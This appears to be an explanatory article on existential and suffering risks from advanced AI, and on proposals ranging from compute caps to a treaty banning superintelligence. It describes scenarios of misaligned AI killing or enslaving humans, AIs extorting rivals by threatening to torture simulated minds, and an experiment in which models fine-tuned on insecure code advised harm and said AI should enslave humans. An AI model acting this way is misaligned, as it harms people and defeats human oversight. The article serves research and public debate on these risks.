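# Existential risk, suffering risk, and the possible harms of restricting AI development

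## What existential risk and suffering risk mean

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or survive but permanently lose most of its prospects. A suffering risk (or "s-risk") is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Both ideas appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people want governments to slow or ban the development of the most powerful AI systems, because such systems might kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. Others reply that enforcing a ban could itself do lasting damage, or that a ban could fail and leave the world with a worse AI than it would otherwise have had. In this dispute, the two concepts together raise the question of whether preventing one catastrophe could make a worse one more likely.

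A few technical terms recur in the debate. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, and a system that doesn't match those intentions is misaligned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early example of misalignment, in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Compute means the chips and computing work used to train and run AI. Lock-in occurs when a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change.

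### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each person would be affected) and its probability. Scope and intensity alone give a grid of six categories.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

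"Terminal" includes more than death. A life sentence is terminal for the prisoner, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. An endurable disaster can still be horrible. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade as endurable, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from it. An existential risk is then one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom refined the wording to specify *premature* extinction and potential for *desirable* future development. The word "desirable" makes it explicit that applying the definition requires some view of what is worth having.

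Whether something counts as an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have.

The part of the definition about potential also covers many political outcomes. Bostrom's list of disasters includes a world government, perhaps produced by a religious or ecological movement, that uses advanced surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow and permanently stops technological progress. It also includes an intolerant global regime that permits only a small fraction of the good things an advanced civilisation could have, which a small group might set up by controlling the first superintelligence. So a runaway AI and a regime that permanently suppressed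 AI would both be existential catastrophes. Bostrom thought a permanent halt to progress was much less probable than sudden extinction, but added that people would have to look at it more closely if technological development slowed substantially. He also raised the possibility that a long delay might qualify, but left it unresolved. If "desirable" means desirable for people alive today, a smooth transition to an advanced future eighty years from now would come too late for almost all of them.

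### What exactly must be lost

Bostrom's wording does not settle what "potential" is, or how certain its loss must be. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considered alternative definitions. The simplest defines existential catastrophe as human extinction. But humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction should count. Extinction would also not necessarily be bad if an intelligent, sentient successor, biological or artificial, replaced *Homo sapiens*. Revised to meet both objections, the definition becomes the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

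This still leaves out futures that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no advanced civilisation ever re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently and keep most people in misery. To include such cases, Greaves counts any event that is at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. This benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction is enormously bad. Greaves grants that some do not, including many who give preventing suffering a very strong priority over creating happiness, and that they would need another measure.

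One way to apply the benchmark is to look at how things actually turn out. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that immediate, painless extinction would take away. Suppose that a totalitarian government takes over the world with the help of AI and seems very likely to last forever. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe. If the regime later collapses, the observer was wrong, though nobody could have known it at the time. The definition also includes some innocent acts. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which by chance changes who is born later and so leads, a century on, to a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe, which is at least odd.

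Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures with each weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if

*expected value before − expected value given the event > α × (expected value before − expected value given immediate extinction)*

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

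To see how this applies to the uncertain dictatorship, suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future, as things stand, has an expected value of 100. A global dictatorship then takes over, with a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it and restore the old prospects. If a future under the regime is worth 5, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has reduced the expected value by about 94, so it counts as an existential catastrophe from the day it happens, even if someone later overthrows the regime.

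The same case is also a problem for the usual definitions in the literature, which refer to humanity's potential. If that potential is the best future still open to humanity, the small chance of escape keeps it intact, so the dictatorship does not count as an existential catastrophe. Potential could instead mean what humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course of action. The dictatorship would still not count, because people who always acted for the best would not stay under it. Greaves concludes that a sensible account of potential amounts to expected value.

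Two refinements follow. Imagine a dictatorship whose AI makes it permanent, although only the inner circle knows this and everyone else reasonably hopes for liberation. One day the public learns the truth. Its estimate of the future collapses, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and the discovery was only news of it. Greaves therefore asks what an event would bring about if it occurred, without treating the event as a clue to what had already happened. (The technical name for this operation is counterfactual imaging.)

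The other refinement concerns duration. Greaves describes a powerful sadist who, in this century, creates and tortures more people than anyone expects to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in an extinction, but Greaves would leave the case out because it is unrealistic and the cases that worry people reduce the value of the whole future. The preferred definition therefore requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Under this definition, an event could involve more suffering than all of history and still not be an existential catastrophe.

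### Suffering risk

Writers came to call that kind of danger, whether permanent or not, a "suffering risk". *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits the researcher Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. The Center is a research group that focuses mainly on preventing such outcomes. Althaus and Gloor originally defined suffering risks as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

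In *S-risks*, a talk for an audience new to the subject, Max Daniel (2017) kept that comparison and specified that the suffering must be severe. Daniel also extended Bostrom's grid to include outcomes more severe than death and wider in scope than the present population. A life of inescapable torture is arguably worse than a fatal car crash, and many people think it would be better for a battery hen never to exist. Extinction would affect all future human generations and remove everything of value, while a suffering catastrophe could reach all sentient life in the universe, including artificial minds if those can suffer, and would add things that are bad in themselves. Daniel therefore called suffering risks the worst existential risks, but warned that a risk can be the worst in scope and severity and still deserve little effort if it is improbable enough or if nobody can do anything about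 it.

### Where the two concepts overlap

Many outcomes would be both existential and suffering catastrophes, and some would be only one. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating the two categories as entirely separate or treating one as part of the other. The table has one example of each combination.

| | Vast suffering | No vast suffering |
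|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe** | A stable global tyranny keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations | A misaligned AI kills every human, and no suffering minds take their place |
| **No existential catastrophe** | 10²⁵ unhappy beings live in a future that also holds 10³⁵ happy ones | A world war with conventional weapons, from which humanity recovers |

Human extinction could be followed by vast suffering or by none. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. It also describes an existential catastrophe without extinction or immense suffering, in which an AI keeps humans as pets and limits their growth.

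The strangest cell is the one with 10²⁵ unhappy beings, an example from Althaus and Gloor. That is about a million billion times the number of people now alive, so the suffering would be vastly greater than any in Earth's history. But this future also has ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. If happiness can make up for suffering, humanity's potential is intact, because it has achieved almost everything it could have except happiness for those 10²⁵ beings.

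Whether a future with vast suffering could still fulfil humanity's potential depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Daniel gives a harder case, in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness the other three quarters. Someone could think this future fulfils humanity's potential only if they held that the happiness outweighs the suffering. The Venn diagrams post points out that, on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. The lower left cell of the table would then be empty.

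### The dispute over the two definitions

Critics objected that comparing future suffering with Earth's past makes the definition far too broad. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could be close to paradise and still contain more total suffering than there has ever been on Earth, just from occasional headaches. Althaus and Gloor's original wording would class both this future and a universe of torture as suffering risks. Daniel's requirement that the suffering be severe excludes the headaches, but not a future in which a tiny minority have wretched lives. Bostrom's definition of existential risk avoids this problem because it measures a loss against everything humanity could achieve. If it used the past as its standard, it would have to include a delay of a few minutes in settling space that meant reaching one star system fewer out of 10²⁰, since even one star system is enormous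 compared with human history, though negligible compared with the rest.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepted the point and revised its definition. The new one covers events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", with significance judged "relative to expected future suffering". This means the probability-weighted total of future suffering, excluding any that nobody can influence. In a comment on the Venn diagrams post, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. The old definition seemed to imply that people ought to prevent a galaxy-wide utopia with headaches, which nobody had intended and which put readers off. It also counted as suffering risks some events too small to be a priority even for someone who cared mainly about suffering, which could make suffering risks in general look unimportant.

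Under the revised definition, the size of an event no longer determines by itself whether it is a suffering risk. If people expect about 10²⁶ unhappy lives in the future as a whole, the event in the earlier example, with its 10²⁵ unhappy beings, accounts for a tenth of the total and is plainly significant. If they expect 10³³, it accounts for one part in a hundred million and is not a suffering risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk kept the example in its essay after revising the definition, but the example now depends on a further assumption about how much suffering to expect elsewhere.

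A drawback of this is that an event can stop being a suffering risk because researchers discover a larger danger, even though the event itself has not changed. The wording also needs care when a disaster is nearly certain. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of suffering, and no other suffering is expected. Expected suffering is already 99 units, so the event's arrival would raise it by only one, and on a literal reading the disaster would barely count. The sensible approach is to compare the future in which the event happens with the future in which it does not. The difference is 100 units, which is more than the expected total.

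People who worry most about suffering also object to Bostrom's definition. Althaus and Gloor called it "unfortunate" because it groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that merely end humanity. Greaves's formula does the same. If extinction is valued at 0 and present prospects at 100, extinction is a loss of 100 points, while a permanent future worth −2,000 is a loss of 2,100. Both losses are far over the threshold, so both get the same name.

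The shared name can mislead anyone who judges a policy by how much it reduces existential risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. A policy would halve the chance of extinction to 10% but create a 1% chance of a permanent future worth −2,000. The policy looks like a success if we count only the total probability of existential catastrophe, which falls from 20% to 11%, but the expected value also falls, from 80 to 69. If the bad future were worth −500 instead, the expected value would rise to 84. Whether the policy helps therefore depends on how much worse than extinction the bad future is, which the total probability doesn't measure.

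Bostrom's broad category makes sense to someone who cares chiefly about the good that humanity might achieve, because extinction and a permanent dystopia would both eliminate nearly all of it and so are roughly equally bad. Someone who cares chiefly about suffering would see the two as very different, and may fear the dystopia more. Each group prefers the term for the outcomes it most wants to prevent.

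Both Daniel and the Center on Long-Term Risk complain that people use "existential risk" as if it meant only extinction. Academic writing is often more careful. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species*, for example, follows Bostrom's 2013 wording and lists irrecoverable collapse and dystopia alongside extinction. Attention may be moving towards those other outcomes. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift, among people whose main concern is the very long-run future, from events that would kill everyone to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. The post presents this as an impression rather than a measurement, and notes that part of the cause may be sociological.

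### Hyperexistential risk

A count of existential risks does not separate extinction from worse outcomes, so a narrower term, "hyperexistential risk", covers only the worse-than-extinction outcomes caused by AI. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which sets out an idea of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines such a risk as a "fate worse than death", meaning an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips are a stock image for a universe that contains nothing of value. Which futures are worse than that depends on one's moral view.

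Hyperexistential risk matches suffering risk only approximately. Ignoranceprior and colleagues doubt that every hyperexistential risk involves vast suffering, since a fate might be worse than death in some other way. They suggest that all suffering risks are arguably hyperexistential, because a universe full of severe suffering would probably be worse than death. But this reasoning does not apply to the future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, which most people would much prefer to extinction.

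Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a separate term is practical. On his account, any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few errors away from one that destroys it, so its designers cannot stay far from ordinary existential catastrophe and must concentrate on avoiding those errors. Far fewer designs seem to lead to hyperexistential catastrophe. Most simple goals would lead a superintelligence to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. To produce something worse than death, its goals would have to favor particular, very bad outcomes, or it would at least have to be able to identify them. Designers might therefore stay far from hyperexistential catastrophe by never building a system that contains the information needed to identify such outcomes.

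Arbital adds that this narrowness is partly a hope, and Althaus and Gloor give a reason to doubt it. They argue that an AI with no concern for suffering could cause it without aiming to, because it would create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful for some other purpose. Only one of the many courses of action open to such an AI would have to be both useful and cruel for this to happen.

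## How advanced AI could cause or prevent suffering on a vast scale

Vast suffering could be a by-product of an AI creating minds that are useful but suffer. It could also come from conflict between powerful agents, or from someone who intends it. Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the danger, because accidents and conflicts can produce suffering that nobody wants.

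Suffering could reach an astronomical scale mainly through digital minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and another estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in terrible conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

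### Whether digital minds could suffer

Nobody knows whether software can suffer. According to Daniel, most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle. That leaves open which systems would suffer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no equivalent of biological drives, values and feelings. If that is right, running a trillion copies of such a model would cause no suffering. The argument does not obviously apply to brain emulations, which copy the workings of a brain in software, or to systems deliberately built to have something like pain.

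The number of suffering systems an AI might create also depends on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI with no regard for suffering would probably create many of them by chance. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, the AI would create systems that suffer less often.

In Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says the sceptical views are "not clearly right" and that nobody will be able to settle the matter for quite a while. People could create vast numbers of suffering beings without realising it, or they could mistakenly spend scarce resources on machines that feel nothing while humans and animals go without. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) considers four futures, which differ in whether AIs are conscious and whether people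 believe they are, and ranks AI suffering as the most significant risk overall. The future in which AIs are conscious but people think they aren't is especially worrying, since few people would see any reason to help.

### Suffering as a by-product

Suffering could arise by this route if a powerful system had a large project that minds capable of suffering would help with, and nothing in its goals counted against their suffering. Daniel's example is an AI that aims only to make paperclips. It might simulate sentient beings to learn more about paperclip production, or to estimate its chances of meeting aliens who would interfere. It might also create worker programs that learn through suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

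Such workers might feel little happiness to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor draw here on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage open-ended play that builds skills, friendships and other resources. An AI could use fear to keep its workers obedient, but it might not want them to accumulate resources of their own. This argument is very speculative, since it takes a theory about why human emotions evolved and applies it to software that an AI would design from scratch. Other designs may work just as well. The philosopher David Pearce, in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026), favours replacing pain with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", so that a mind would register danger as a drop from great happiness to slightly less. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to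 prefer that design unless it also used fewer resources.

Ordinary economic competition could have a similar result without any superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a world populated mostly by uploads (human minds running on computers) that work constantly. If anxious uploads were more productive than contented ones, firms that used them would outcompete the rest. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

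People could also cause suffering without noticing. Daniel suggests that the first sentient digital minds might be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language. *Digital suffering* (2022) proposes creating advanced digital minds only when people have access to their internal states, monitor those states for functional signs of suffering, and keep the systems from entering states that show such signs. The paper finds that this safeguard works best for brain emulations and considers other kinds of digital mind morally risky to build. The safeguard also depends on the people in charge wanting to check for suffering.

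### Suffering from conflict

Suppose two powerful agents want incompatible things, and one of them cares about suffering. The other could threaten to create large numbers of suffering minds unless it gets its way. Nobody need suffer if the threat works, but if the target refuses, the other agent might carry it out, perhaps so that others will believe its next threat.

Neither side has to value suffering for its own sake. Daniel illustrates this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* about a man whose job is to persuade uploads to run people's homes. When one refuses, he tries to make her obey by speeding up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

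In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni explains how very intelligent agents could fail to settle a dispute even when a deal would leave both better off than a fight. In his example, two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can build a successor that will irrevocably demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both could lock in the demand before discovering that the other has too. They would then be committed to claims that add up to 120%. AIs may be better than people at making such commitments, because they could bind a successor to instructions that others can inspect. The same ability could help them cooperate. For instance, each could commit to keeping a bargain if and only if the other has made the same commitment.

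As a remedy, DiGiovanni proposes a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. One version gives an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that its designer makes it care about slightly more than what it originally valued. The goal might be that nobody ever prints a certain meaningless number. An extortionist would then do best to threaten to print the number. The AI would concede as much as it would have before, but if the bargaining failed, the extortionist would print the number instead of running a torture simulation.

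DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt such methods by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. An early AI might make a crude commitment that rules them out. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. That rule is sensible in most circumstances, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve the change. Agents might also make larger demands once they expected conflict to be less harmful, which would give others reason to refuse the scheme.

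Aligning each AI with its owner would not remove the danger, because the owners may be in conflict. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* makes this point and argues that intelligence may not be enough to avoid a catastrophic fight, though it acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree". Sotala and Gloor warn that even giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering could backfire, because rival AIs could have an incentive to create suffering to coerce it.

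### Suffering that someone intends

Deliberate cruelty requires someone who wants others to suffer and has the power to make them suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that the Romans watched gladiators who were forced to fight, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer severely. Technology could remove some present limits on cruelty, for example by letting a torturer keep a victim alive indefinitely or heal every injury to inflict it again. In an ordinary computer game, one player may kill thousands of characters. If such characters were sentient, the victims could outnumber everyone else in the civilisation many times over.

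An arrangement that seems generous could have a similar effect. If the creators of the first superintelligence told it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happened there, Sotala and Gloor think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. Such people would be hard to identify beforehand. *What is malevolence?*, which covers traits such as sadism, spitefulness and vengefulness, warns that highly malevolent people can be difficult to recognise and that these traits are compatible with having moral convictions.

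The AI itself might also be malicious. In 2017 Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose ultimate goal was to cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) is now "primarily concerned" with deliberately created suffering. That includes threats made in a conflict, but the agenda now also covers other motives. *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits to study.

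One reason for this interest is an experiment listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. For some models, as many as half of the responses were misaligned. The experiment showed that hostile behaviour can emerge in a model that nobody trained to be generally hostile, though giving malicious advice is far from having a lasting desire to hurt anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished work on whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. It also reports a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model to display the bad trait during training. When they later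 drop the instruction, the model displays the trait much less.

### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could prevent vast suffering as well as cause it. Competition can push people into outcomes that almost none of them want. If every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, nearly everyone would be better off, but no country has an incentive to go first. A superintelligence that became the world's highest decision-making authority could end such competition and stop people from using technology for cruelty. A world government might be able to do the same, but Sotala and Gloor doubt that one will form soon.

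A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have the same power to do harm. They divide the possible harm into three categories.

| Category | What the superintelligence does | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | Builds robots or programs that suffer as they work | Pain turns out to be an efficient way to control them |
| Mind crime | Runs simulations that contain sentient beings | It replays the evolution of life on Earth for scientific purposes, including the suffering of wild animals |
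| Flawed realisation | Pursues goals that resemble human values but contain a serious error | It gives too much weight to a harmful traditional value |

Even an AI that counts suffering as bad might create suffering subroutines. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that aimed to maximise total happiness and acted on that estimate might build robots that suffer, because developing ones that don't would take longer. To illustrate a harmful traditional value, Sotala and Gloor give the example of some people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. Flawed realisation comes from a near miss, in which an AI's aims are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces terrible results.

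They also suggest that designers may find it much easier to stop an AI from creating suffering than to give it all of humanity's values. If a system's main goal failed a safety test, a modest backup goal could take over, such as buying time for people to solve alignment properly. People would still have to agree on the test and make sure the backup took over at the right moment.

Many of the harms that superintelligence might prevent, such as the suffering of overworked uploads and sentient game characters, depend on technologies that would probably arrive much later without advanced AI. This weakens the case for using superintelligence to prevent suffering, because a halt to AI development would delay much of the problem along with the solution. A halt would not in itself help farmed and wild animals, which are already suffering.

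### Why human control does not remove the risk

Factory farming is the standard example of vast suffering under human control. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Most of the people responsible wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals, but the animals had no say. Digital workers could be in the same position if they were profitable and few people believed they could suffer.

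Jonathan Leighton, who runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and David Veldran develop this worry in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), a paper they released in July. They divide the risks into three categories:

- **Human misuse of AI.** Governments could use AI for surveillance and repression, companies could use it to make factory farming more efficient, and either could create suffering AIs while pursuing something else.
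- **Uncontrolled, misaligned AI.** A system could exploit people as resources, or inflict suffering to make them comply.
- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values.** A system could faithfully adopt society's present values and spread factory farming, wild animal suffering or suffering digital minds on a far larger scale.

Leighton and Veldran emphasize the last of these most. They think aligning AI with current values could lock in "our present moral blind spots". Their list also includes unemployment and addictive products, which aren't usually considered suffering risks. They recommend keeping AI under responsible human control, but their first category shows that control alone is not enough.

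Obedient AI could make some of these dangers worse. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will also obey people with terrible aims. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically leaves out the interests of animals, and worries that AI could make their suffering more intense or impossible to reverse.

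There are also reasons for optimism about human control. Sotala and Gloor quote the writer Ben West's remark that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People farm animals in cruel ways because it is efficient, and they would stop for the same reason if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for slave labour. West concedes that the efficient choice could also involve more suffering, as it might in the game worlds.

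The researcher Carl Shulman argues that even slightly benevolent civilisations would probably contain more happiness than suffering. If intense pleasure and intense pain take the same resources to produce, a weak preference for pleasure could be enough to make happiness outweigh suffering. This makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but the amount of suffering could still be astronomical even if there were more happiness. Extortionists would also have access to the technology for producing intense pain.

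Another argument is that if humans survive and stay in charge, they can reflect on their values and correct their mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues, however, that people might settle distant parts of space before they had reflected enough, and that the distances would then make it very hard for the separate civilisations to agree on anything. People still disagree about whether human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Brian Tomasik has offered a rough estimate of how the two compare.

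### How likely vast suffering is

Published judgments differ on how likely suffering risks are compared with extinction. Sotala and Gloor consider suffering risks comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity. Daniel claims that they are "not much more unlikely" than AI-caused extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala says that some colleagues thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious in its later guide, where it says that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than extinction. Daniel, however, was talking about suffering risks in general, not only the worst ones.

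Daniel argues that the routes to vast suffering require only digital sentience and superintelligence, which people who worry about AI already take seriously. That makes vast suffering possible, but not necessarily about as probable as extinction. A misaligned AI could kill everyone without creating any sentient minds. It would cause vast suffering as a by-product only if digital minds can be sentient and the AI has a use for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 20% chance of a hostile AI takeover, a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, and a 20% chance that an AI in power would then create them in huge numbers, the chance of vast suffering by this route is 2%, a tenth of the chance of a takeover. Conflict and human-controlled futures would add to that total, but nobody knows by how much.

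The same reasoning applies to the objection that a universe full of suffering is too specific an outcome to happen unless someone aims for it. Daniel replies, as Althaus and Gloor do, that suffering can be a means to other goals. How specific the outcome is then depends on how often suffering minds are the most useful ones, which is unknown. Sotala and Gloor add that many things have to go right for a civilisation to flourish, so random changes will tend to make things worse. This is a better reason to expect the loss of what people value than to expect misery, because an empty universe would also be a failure.

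Some people compare concern about suffering risks to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it however improbable it is. Daniel rejects the comparison because Pascal had no good reason to think one kind of hell more probable than its rivals, whereas the case for suffering risks relies on scientific theories and knowledge of how the world works. His reply shows that the scenarios aren't arbitrary, since each has a cause we can understand and some have partial precedents, such as factory farming. But this would not defend someone who put the probability at one in a trillion and still gave the risk priority because the stakes were so large.

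Daniel also warns that people tend to underestimate how likely unprecedented events are, because they judge probability by how easily they can recall an example. For the same reason, a vivid story like the one that opens Daniel's talk can lead people to overestimate a risk.

There are no past cases to check these estimates against. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, 2025), also listed on the Center's *Research* page, discusses how hard it is to find non-arbitrary probabilities for effects in the far future. It explores setting aside the consequences we are clueless about, and concludes that this would favour helping people in the near term. The Center's guide offers a partial answer, which is that forecasters need not predict the whole future if they can tell which long-lasting state of the world an action makes more likely, and which of those states is more prone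 to vast suffering. According to the guide, this may also be very difficult. Experiments can help with parts of the problem, such as whether a certain kind of training makes an AI spiteful, but they cannot yet show whether a superintelligence would find suffering minds useful.

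## What restricting AI development would involve, and the case for it

Proposals to restrict AI range from a few weeks' wait before a company uses a new model to a worldwide ban with no set end. The possible harms depend on how a restriction is carried out. A company can delay its own model without inspectors, but a worldwide ban requires some way of finding secret data centres and stopping anyone who refuses to comply.

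### From short waits to a worldwide ban

The mildest proposals let development continue but slow it at particular points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines such a law for the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). A wait helps only if someone tests the model in that time and can act on a bad result. Amodei's outline provides for this through the evaluators and a government power to block risky training. He opposes an outright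 pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely.

SB 27, a bill that a California senator introduced in December 2026, would also limit compute. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. After any change to a model, a developer would also have to wait a set period before using it to automate AI research. The developer could sell access to the model in the meantime, so the rule would slow the feedback loop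 in which AI speeds up AI research without cutting off the developer's income. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope it would allow time to arrange a more durable slowdown.

Other proposals would prepare for a pause without starting one. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A single company could also pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a developer that gets ahead of its rivals and uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause would end when a competitor caught up, and it would not require a new enforcement agency. But Bostrom thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for such a pause.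 Two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities could instead suspend their large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle.

A government could also impose a moratorium at home. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A softer version would let development proceed once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory, but doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

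In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose the most severe restrictions. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people through the transition.

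### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a worldwide ban in fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They describe their numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the detailed rules.

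The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

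| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Anything below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

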